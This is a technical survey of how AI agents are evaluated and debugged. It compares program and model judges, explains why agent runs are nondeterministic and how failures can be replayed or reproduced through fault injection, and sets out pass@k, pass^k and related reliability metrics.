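Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read each run and judge whether it met the requirements. The other methods use a program to make the final decision, although language models wrote much of the code for Near-Miss and MANTRA. The table shows what people found when they reviewed the checks.

| Method | Who decides | Result of human review |
| --- | --- | --- |
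| SafeActBench | a program, using requirements written by researchers | 3 of 150 accepted actions and 2 of 150 rejected ones misjudged |
| Near-Miss | a program written by Claude Sonnet 4 | no errors in about 400 runs |
| Near-Miss, alternative version | a program written by GPT-5.1-Codex | only 35% to 41% of reported near-misses were real |
| MANTRA | a program, using checks written by GPT-5.4 | a few faulty tasks removed |
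| Corrupt success | GPT-5 | 94% to 95% of 131 flagged airline runs confirmed |

A program gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. The version from GPT-5.1-Codex often missed a lookup that the agent had made, and would have reported a near-miss rate of 17% to 20% in runs where the true rate was 7%. People can find and correct such an error once, whereas a model judge can make a new mistake on every run. The review of GPT-5's verdicts covered only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so it doesn't estimate how many violations GPT-5 missed, including in its own runs.

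Programs have difficulty checking free text. A ledger can show that an agent read Mei Brown's profile, but a reader has to notice that the agent's summary contradicts the profile. It makes sense to use a program to check lookups, arguments and order, and a model to check only what the agent said.

### Whether the procedure is stricter than the task needs

A procedure can require more than is necessary for a good outcome. In one SafeActBench case, Claude Opus 5 made every required lookup and correctly issued no refund, but failed because it labelled its decision "block" instead of "defer". *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) found that 151 of 164 runs with a correct final state (92%) violated at least one check on the trajectory. Violations are so common among these runs that many of them probably matter little, and the paper notes that their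 severity depends on the domain.

Good procedure checks answer part of this objection by accepting any equivalent evidence. Lin and colleagues tested their evaluator on 175 runs that established the required facts in unusual ways, for example by combining several observations. It initially rejected four because of a date-handling error, and accepted all 175 after they fixed it. Two reviewers judged whether each of 813 requirements was necessary and agreed on 93%.

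Some requirements, such as getting a patient's consent before sharing their data, matter even when skipping them leaves the final state unchanged. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 254 of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome broke a procedural rule. The most common breach was a missing permission, usually the patient's consent.

For ordinary lookups, the main reply is that an agent that skips the check may pass a benchmark by luck but will make errors in deployment. Suppose 3% of customers who say they booked this morning are mistaken or lying. An agent that always believes them will make about 30 wrong cancellations per 1,000 such requests. In a benchmark task where the customer tells the truth, the same agent passes every time. Repeating the task does not expose the problem, because the customer's claim is true in every run, so an agent that never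 checks can still get a perfect pass^k.

An end-state check can detect that an agent skips verification if the benchmark includes a second version of the task in which the claim is false. Some customers in the airline tasks lie, and agents without gates almost always failed the one such task that Reddy and colleagues examined closely. But this method requires a false version for every condition that an agent might not verify, whereas a trajectory check can find the omission in a single run.

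*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, judges each run's outcome and process separately. An agent that files a bank dispute for the right transaction but omits a required disclosure passes on outcome but fails on process. An operator can then see the omission, which a combined score would hide, and decide how much it matters.

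## Reproducing a failure

An engineer who finds in the logs that an agent wrongly cancelled an airline booking usually wants to reproduce the mistake before fixing it. But giving the agent the same task often produces a different run, even if the airline's database is deterministic, because the agent may choose a different action at the first step.

### Why the same task gives different runs

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a model's output is a fixed function of its weights, its input text, the state of the random number generator and the numerical details of the computation. In a working system, some of these usually change between runs. The table adapts the paper's list of what can vary.

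| Source | What differs between runs | How to hold it fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | the random draws that choose each token | use temperature zero, or save the generator's state |
| Numerical computation | rounding, which can change the token probabilities | control how the server groups and stores its calculations |
| Model updates | the weights or serving software behind an unchanged name | keep the weights, or request a dated version |
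| Context | retrieved documents, memory, the list of tools | save the exact text that the model received |
| Harness | parsing rules, retries, time limits | record the version and settings |
| Simulated user | the customer's replies | replay the recorded messages |
| Live services | data, clock times, outages | use a snapshot or recorded responses |

Temperature zero removes the random draws, but the probabilities can still change because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Starting from 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changes mainly to batching. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects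 the order of the additions, so the answer one user gets can depend on how many others are using the service. The paper rejects, as the main cause, the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add up the numbers differently each time. It convinced Willison (2025), a software developer who had believed that explanation.

The remedy from He and colleagues is to calculate in an order that does not depend on the batch, which made Qwen3-8B deterministic in their demonstration. *LLM-42* (2026) criticises this as too restrictive and proposes a different method. Customers who rent a model from a provider usually can't apply either method themselves.

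Reusing stored calculations has a similar effect. An agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, so servers save time by reusing their earlier work on the unchanged part. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tool-use episodes at temperature zero, sending one request at a time to rule out effects from batching. Repeated runs matched in every token when the server recomputed everything. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B's output differed from the recomputed run in 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits. Restoring the stored calculations reproduced the output exactly. Because these calculations are not part of the request, saving the request alone is not enough to reproduce the answer.

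A simulated customer adds a second model with the same sources of variation. Recorded messages can replace the customer only while the agent asks the same questions in the same order. If the agent asks why the customer is cancelling before it asks for the booking number, the next recorded reply answers the wrong question. Recorded tool results have the same limitation, but a deterministic environment can compute the correct response to a new call.

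### How much identical runs differ

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with deterministic tools and a temperature of 1. The sequences of tool names in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the arguments had an average similarity of 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

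Most differences in arguments were harmless, such as a different wording of the same search. Differences in tool choice were more closely related to errors. Model-task pairs with stable tool sequences succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest, although an ambiguous request could cause both the instability and the errors. In 60% of cases, the first difference appeared within the first two calls. Since most of these tasks need only a few calls, this may not hold for runs of fifty steps.

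Making the model deterministic does not always make the results repeatable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) combined temperature zero with batch-independent calculation for agents that operate a desktop computer. One model, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded in 29.0% of runs but solved only 20.5% of the tasks in all three attempts, so its outcomes still varied. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop, which is not a deterministic environment.

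Even the appearance of the initial state can affect how reliably an agent succeeds. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

### Replaying actions and rerunning the model

"Reproducing" a failed run can mean three different operations, which answer different questions.

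| Operation | What it can show | What to save |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay the recorded actions in a fresh environment | whether the same actions lead to the same responses and final state | initial state, environment version, actions in order, and tool results for comparison |
| Rerun the model from a saved point | how often the agent fails from that situation, and whether a change there helps | the state at that point, the exact history including user messages and tool results, contract, harness version, model version and settings |
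| Rerun the whole task | how often the agent fails at the task | initial state, contract, harness version, model version, settings, and the simulated user's model and instructions |

Replaying the actions requires no model, so it can't explain why the agent chose them, but it does check the record. If every response matches the original, the engineer can stop the replay just before the mistake and continue from there. The replay must leave out any calls that a gate blocked.

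Restoring a saved copy of the state is quicker, but the copy may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a benchmark whose tools fail at random at a chosen rate. They replaced the model with a fixed program and saved the state at 24 points. Copies restored from the same point with the same random seed always behaved identically to each other. But they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when the tools failed 20% of the time.

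The benchmark generates its failures from a sequence of pseudo-random numbers, and the saved state did not include the current position in that sequence. Saving the position removed every difference. Replaying the actions from the start also worked, because it advanced the sequence to the right position. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Comparing final scores would also have missed it, because they were the same in every case.

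### How many reruns to expect

If a failure occurs in a share *q* of independent runs, the probability of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% probability, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

For a failure rate of 10%, the right side is 28.4, so the engineer needs 29 runs. A rate of 50% requires 5 runs, and a rate of 1% requires 299.

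The same arithmetic applies when testing a repair. An agent that still fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that the repair worked. The formula also requires runs that can differ. In a deterministic engine like the one Woo and colleagues used, repeating the same request gives no new information.

Starting from a point saved just before the agent's mistake can reduce the number of runs needed to reproduce the failure. Suppose one run in five reaches the situation in which the agent makes its mistake, and half of those runs fail. The overall failure rate is then 10%, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 full runs, but only five runs from the saved point.

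Failures may become harder to reproduce as agents improve. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to collect repeatable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash in a simulated back office of an online retailer. The agent passed 92% of the tasks at the first attempt. Only three of the 210 first attempts failed and then failed again in at least one of two repeats. When the researchers restarted those three runs from a saved point, the agent succeeded at least 60% of the time.

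### Changing one element at a saved point

An engineer can test a suspected cause by restoring the situation just before it appeared, changing only that element, and letting the agent continue several times. The same number of continuations without the change provides the comparison. This is better than removing the cause and rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on managing an agent's context, advises against full reruns because the new run may diverge for unrelated reasons.

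Canale and Soulis use this method to score how well models diagnose failures. Their retailer's database is deterministic, and the software replays every action up to the chosen step and checks that each response matches the record byte for byte. A diagnosing model reads the failed run, chooses a step *t* and proposes one replacement action *a′*. The original agent then continues from there *k* times. For comparison, it also continues *k* times after repeating its own action *a* at the same step. If *s*(*a′*) and *s*(*a*) are the numbers of continuations that succeed, the score is

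$$\frac{s(a') - s(a)}{k},$$

expressed in percentage points, with *k* equal to 5. The comparison matters because an agent may recover without help. When the researchers restored a randomly chosen step and repeated the agent's own action, it went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

In one failed run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43 with one that led to success in all five continuations. With the original email, the agent succeeded in one of five, so these replacements scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent failed in all five continuations. With the original refund, it succeeded in three of five, so this change scored −60 points.

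An engineer can change other elements in the same way, such as a tool description, an error message or the model itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four changes to the history: repairing an earlier error, attributing the same text to a different source, substituting neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error. These changes affect only what the agent reads, so deleting a mistaken cancellation from the history does not restore the booking. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the engineer has to start from before the cancellation.

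Without the comparison, a step can look responsible for a failure it had nothing to do with. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If the continuations are random and the agent would recover 27.7% of the time anyway, an unrelated step would pass this test 62% of the time with three replacements (1 − 0.723³ = 0.62).

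Some failures occur only when two mistakes combine. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility among steps using Shapley values, which average the effect of changing a step over all the orders in which the steps could be changed. In an artificial example where two of three steps jointly determined the outcome, the method assigned those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and the third about 0. Shah has validated the method only on artificial models with known answers, not on real failed runs.

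When testing a change on many tasks, it helps to compare each task's result with and without the change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores tasks whose result stays the same. If *b* tasks improve and *c* get worse, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). With 12 improvements and 3 regressions, it is 81/15 = 5.4, above the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level.

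### How well models locate the decisive step

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, so engineers would like a model to find the step that caused the failure by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When collection to test how well models do this. Models were better at locating the step when they read the log a little at a time, but better at naming the responsible agent when they read it all at once.

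Accuracy is still low. Shah puts the best result on Who&When at about 14%, but *FALAT* (2026), published in the same month, reached 46.0% on the automatically generated runs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones. FALAT searches the dependencies between steps instead of relying on one reading of the log. Its tests suggest that using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem on its own.

Such scores depend on human labels, and a simple guess can score well. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always choosing the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of failures in existing benchmarks. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

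*ReplayRCA* also reports more encouraging results for current models. Across 62 failures, the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points over the comparison, and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. Since any effective replacement counts, a model can score well without finding the earliest mistake. The researchers selected failures that recurred reliably, so the results provide little evidence about intermittent ones.

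A model that can find the step afterwards could not necessarily have prevented the failure. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it was given the complete run and told that the run had failed. It scored 30.6 when it monitored the same runs as they unfolded and could intervene once before an irreversible action. It often intervened early by making the agent read another record, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards.

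### Injecting faults

An engineer who can create a rare fault doesn't need to wait for it. Fault injection means deliberately making a component fail or return a wrong result. For example, AFT-Bench interrupts a tool call. Because the engineer knows what went wrong and where, the run can test both the agent and any method of diagnosis.

AgentChaos changes a language model's responses before they reach the agent. It intercepts them in the program that handles web requests, so the agent's code stays the same. The six kinds of fault are errors, timeouts, empty responses, truncated responses, garbled text and responses in the wrong format. A fault can occur once, on every call, at random on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. Combinations of faults and faults at particular positions bring the total to 65 configurations.

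The table shows the drop in single-run success for four agent systems on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The drops are in percentage points, averaged over the fault configurations.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
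| Seed 1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder passes its work through a planner, a coder and a debugger in sequence, so an early fault affects everything that follows. AgentChaos concludes that a system's design determines its robustness, and that the systems rank in the same order with all four models. Its figures support only part of this, because although MapCoder does worst with every model, EvoMAC loses the least with Claude and the second most with the other three.

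Mini-SE, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points, but its developers tested it on the much harder SWE-bench Pro. An agent that solves few tasks without faults has fewer points to lose. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the success rate with faults by the rate without them. By this measure, a drop from 90% to 80% gives 0.89, while a drop from 20% to 10% gives 0.50.

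Truncated responses did the most damage in AgentChaos. Agents usually notice a server error and try again, but they can mistake the first 30% of a response for a complete answer. Only 4.3% of truncation cases were diagnosed correctly. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects ten kinds of fault into several parts of an agent system. DeepSeek-v4-pro identified the kind of fault correctly in 24.8% of cases, and smaller models did so in 13.6% to 19.2%.

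For an agent in a deterministic environment, faults in tool responses are often more relevant. *AgentCheck* (2026) records the agent's tool calls and then changes some of the responses. Five agent configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to execute properly, but only about 4.8 when it returned bad data. This agrees with Kraishan's finding that agents detect obvious faults more readily than subtle ones.

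*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) makes faults repeatable by choosing them with a seeded random number generator and logging each one. But the agent's calls can still differ between runs with the same seed. If a fault is due on the fifth call and the agent makes an extra lookup before then, the fault may hit a different tool.

If injecting a fault reproduces a failure, the fault can cause that failure, but it may not have caused the original one. An engineer who suspects that a timeout led to a duplicate payment still needs to find the timeout at that point in the original run's log. The engineer can then restore the state before the payment, continue the run with and without the timeout, and compare the results.

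## Measuring success over repeated runs

An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time. Researchers therefore run each task several times and combine the results. How they combine them can change which agent looks better.

### At least one success, or no failures

Two measures with similar names answer opposite questions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent solves task *t* with probability *p_t* and there are *T* tasks, then

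$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

For *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because customer service offers no such choice, as a failed attempt may already have cancelled somebody's flight.

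Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Always the same 80% of tasks | 80% chance on every task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single run | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |

The first agent is easier to deploy because the operator can find the requests it cannot handle in a few test runs and send those to a human. The second agent could fail on any request.

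Pass^k measures whether success on a given task repeats, so pass^8 is different from the chance that the next eight customers all get the right result. If each customer brings a different task drawn at random, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, for both agents. An operator can estimate how many customers will be served badly from the single-run rate.

Pass^k always lies between the single-run rate and that rate raised to the power *k*, and the closer it is to the single-run rate, the more the failures are concentrated on the same tasks. When Yao and colleagues published τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in one run and about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 2% in all eight. Its failures were therefore concentrated on some tasks, though it solved many other tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

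Some evaluations use a much larger *k*. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test described in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026), checks the records an agent leaves to see whether it succeeds twenty times in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing so on a task, an agent must succeed in 99.5% of its attempts.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows *p_t* exactly, so evaluators estimate the two measures from the number of successes *c* in *n* runs of each task:

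$$\widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{n-c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The first formula counts all the ways to pick *k* of the *n* runs and gives the share of picks that contain only successes. The second formula is 1 minus the share of picks that contain only failures.

With 8 successes in 10 runs, only one of the 45 ways to pick eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 for that task is 1/45, or 2.2%. With 9 successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with 7 it would have been 0. The table shows how often each estimate occurs if the agent's true success rate on the task is 80%, which means its true pass^8 is 16.8%.

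| Successes in 10 runs | Estimate of pass^8 | How often this happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30.2% |
| 9 | 20% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 10.7% |

No row is very close to the true value, although the average over all rows is exactly 16.8%. Estimating the success rate as *c*/*n* and raising it to the eighth power gives less erratic values, but they are too high on average, at 28.7% in this example.

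Averaging over tasks removes much of the noise. For 50 tasks like this one, the standard error of pass^8 would be about 4 percentage points, still large enough to hide many differences between leading models. Evaluators can reduce the standard error by running each task far more than *k* times, or by reporting pass^*k* for a smaller *k*.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k does not show whether an agent can handle a rephrased request or detect its own failures. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues proposed a broader set of twelve measures, using four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

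| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | outcome | success or failure across runs of the same task |
| | action mix | how often each type of action occurs in different runs |
| | action order | the sequence of actions in different runs |
| | resources | cost, time and number of calls across runs |
| Robustness | fault | accuracy with and without injected tool failures |
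| | environment | accuracy with and without changed field names and data formats |
| | prompt | accuracy with original and rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | calibration | stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| | discrimination | confidence in successful and in failed runs |
| | Brier score | each run's confidence and its result |
| Safety | compliance | share of tasks without a broken rule |
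| | harm severity | how serious the violations are when they occur |

The formula for outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t),$$

where *p̂_t* is the share of runs of task *t* that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Reliable failure therefore earns full marks, while in pass^k it earns nothing.

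Agents look more consistent than they are when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five results can't split evenly between successes and failures. The second agent in the earlier example, which has an 80% chance of success on every task, would average 0.49 instead of 0.36.

Fault robustness is the ratio of two accuracies, limited to 1 so that an agent earns no bonus if it happens to do better with faults:

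$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

Here Acc₀ is the accuracy under normal conditions. The other two robustness scores have the same form.

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. They ran each task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and five more times with rephrased instructions. At the end of each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

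Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, but their outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in different orders.

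On τ-bench, all the models were overconfident, and for most of them confidence predicted which runs had succeeded no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An operator of the other models could not have used their confidence to decide which conversations a human should review.

Most models scored close to 1 on fault robustness, which seems to contradict the large losses that other researchers measured after injecting faults. The published pseudocode suggests that the scores may be high because agents rarely encountered a fault. The software selects 20% of calls for a fault but then retries each of them up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. About 81% of runs with ten tool calls would therefore contain no fault that the agent could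 see.

### Weights, judges and safety

Rabanser and colleagues combine the measures into one overall score:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(R_{\text{Con}} + R_{\text{Pred}} + R_{\text{Rob}}).$$

Consistency is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores. The trajectory score is the average of the scores for action mix and action order. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score alone.

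Even with equal weights, the parts of a score that vary most between agents have the most effect on differences in the total. In March 2026, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of Princeton's HAL agent leaderboard, listed 13 agents on the 26 tasks. Their predictability ranged from 0.41 to 0.87, while their consistency ranged only from 0.62 to 0.82 and their robustness from 0.85 to 0.99. Differences in the total therefore come mostly from predictability.

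The Brier score depends heavily on accuracy, although the researchers describe their metrics as independent of it. The score is 1 minus the average of (*c_i* − *y_i*)², where *c_i* is the agent's confidence, between 0 and 1, and *y_i* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reports full confidence therefore gets a score equal to its success rate. Since the agents were overconfident on τ-bench, a more accurate agent would look more "reliable" even if nothing else had changed.

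The choice of scale also affects the comparison between reliability and accuracy. The 13 agents' accuracy ranged from 32.1% to 83.1%, but their overall reliability ranged only from 0.68 to 0.88, partly because every agent scored close to the maximum on several components. A small rise in overall reliability over two years is therefore not directly comparable with a large rise in accuracy.

Outcome consistency supports the finding better because it has room to improve. The most accurate agent scored highest, at 0.77, but the agent that solved only 32.1% of the tasks came second, at 0.69, and an agent with 78.5% accuracy scored just 0.50. High accuracy therefore did not guarantee repeatable results. Because a weak agent can also score high, this measure should be read alongside the success rate.

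GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged whether agents had broken rules. On τ-bench, it checked for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and policy exceptions made under pressure. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. A program could have checked many of these amounts against the database, so the study did not need a model to judge them.

Model judges can be fairly accurate. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave around people, a judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of sampled items, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But judges also add variation. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi et al. (2026) had a model score records of research agents on ten dimensions. Scores differed by 0.00 to 0.16 on average when the model judged the same record twice, and by 0.02 to 0.23 between two runs of the same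 agent. On two of the ten dimensions, scores differed more between judgements than between runs.

The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but severe harm, and they recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate barrier to deployment. This is sensible, but their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that does the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that breaks a minor rule, with severity 0.25, in 4% of tasks.

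The severity figures for good agents are also based on very few cases. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, so a compliance score of 0.99 means that about one run had a violation.

### Scores in late 2026

Results on the original τ-bench no longer show how the newest models compare. The maintainers of Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard have stopped adding models while they concentrate on reliability. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026) ranked GPT-5.1 first on τ²-bench's airline tasks, with 80.0%, on 20 November 2026. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers, keeps the simulated customer, step limit and grading fixed. It runs the test to compare providers rather than models, so the first place of GPT-5.1, a year-old model, is weak evidence about which current model is best.

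Repeated-run scores are available mainly for somewhat older models. In Kang and colleagues' tests on τ²-bench, GPT-5.4's pass^4 without any added check ranged from 19.3% for telecom to 59.6% for retail. The table adds results from similar benchmarks, in percent. CAR-bench tests in-car assistants, Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, and OSWorld tests desktop computer use.

| Task version | Harness | Model | Single run | pass^3 |
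| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAR-bench, development set, June 2026 | organisers' baseline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 58 |
| CAR-bench, development set, June 2026 | organisers' baseline | GPT-5 | 65 | 54 |
| CAR-bench, development set, June 2026 | organisers' baseline | GPT-5.2 | 68 | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | not reported |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | GPT-5.5 | 78.2 | not reported |
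| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | not reported |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 33.8 | not reported |
| OSWorld | Agent S3 | GPT-5 | 57.6 | 45.4 |
| OSWorld | benchmark's default script | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 ranks first of the three models on single runs and last on pass^3. Pass^3 scores also vary with the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of the basic tasks in all three runs but only 46% of those with ambiguous requests.

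A score also means little without the harness and task version. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard has GPT-5.5 five points higher in one harness than in another. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists two more results for the same model on version 2.1: 88.0%, reported by OpenAI, and about 81% in a harness used by Anthropic. The gap between versions is far larger. Claude Fable 5's score in the same harness drops by almost 50 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0 because that version's 74 tasks are much harder.

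Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran 17 models three times on each of 21 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, passed 58 of its 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were on the one task it never solved, and the other two were on either one task or two. It therefore solved 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs, which gives a rough pass^3 estimate of 86% or 90%, compared with a single-run rate of 92% and a pass@3 of 95%.

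### Desktop tasks and elementary questions

In the April 2026 study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10), but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It therefore solved roughly 42% of the tasks in some runs but not in others.

Some of this inconsistency came from the instructions. The researchers rewrote them to state what the checker would test for, which raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. Its single-run rate rose to 68.1%. With the original instructions, it reached 64.5% even when it was allowed up to five retries after being told only that it had failed. A vague task can therefore make an agent look unreliable when it is choosing between reasonable interpretations.

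Current models also give inconsistent answers to questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 short text and image questions in families of four close variants. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when success required consistent answers across repeated attempts and the variants. The best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

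These are single questions without tools, so the gap comes from the model and not from a harness or a simulated customer. The gap is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrongly at least once in four attempts. Perception also caused most of the errors, as 73% of the wrong answers involved images. An agent reading database records does not have that problem.

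### Intervals over tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the requests an agent might receive, and a different sample would have given a different score. For the average success rate over *T* tasks with *n* runs each, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(V + \frac{W}{n}\right)},$$

where *V* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *W* is the average of *p_t*(1 − *p_t*), the variance between runs of the same task. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

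Running each task more times reduces only the error from variation between runs. On 50 tasks with one run each, two agents with 80% success rates both have a standard error of 5.7 points. With eight runs per task, the error falls to 2.0 points for an agent with an 80% chance on every task. It stays at 5.7 points for an agent that always solves the same tasks, because repeating those runs adds no information.

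*Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), a test on private business software by the company Specific Labs, has 640 scored runs but only ten tasks. Each of its eight configurations had 80 runs, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of them. Treating the 80 runs as independent gives a standard error of 5.4 points. If the agent always solved or always failed each task, the standard error would be about 15 points. The actual standard error must be between these two values.

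The bootstrap does the same job without a formula and works for pass^k too. A program draws *T* tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It should draw each task with all its runs, since drawing single runs would wrongly treat them as independent.

Intervals also need to account for related tasks. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, a model called Sol solved 71 of 84 hard tasks and a reference solver solved 79. The difference in success rate was −0.10, with an interval from −0.18 to −0.01. When the researchers drew whole families of related tasks instead of individual tasks, the interval ran from −0.19 to 0.00, so the difference was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench combine the same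 small faults in different ways, so intervals that treat them as unrelated are probably too narrow as well.

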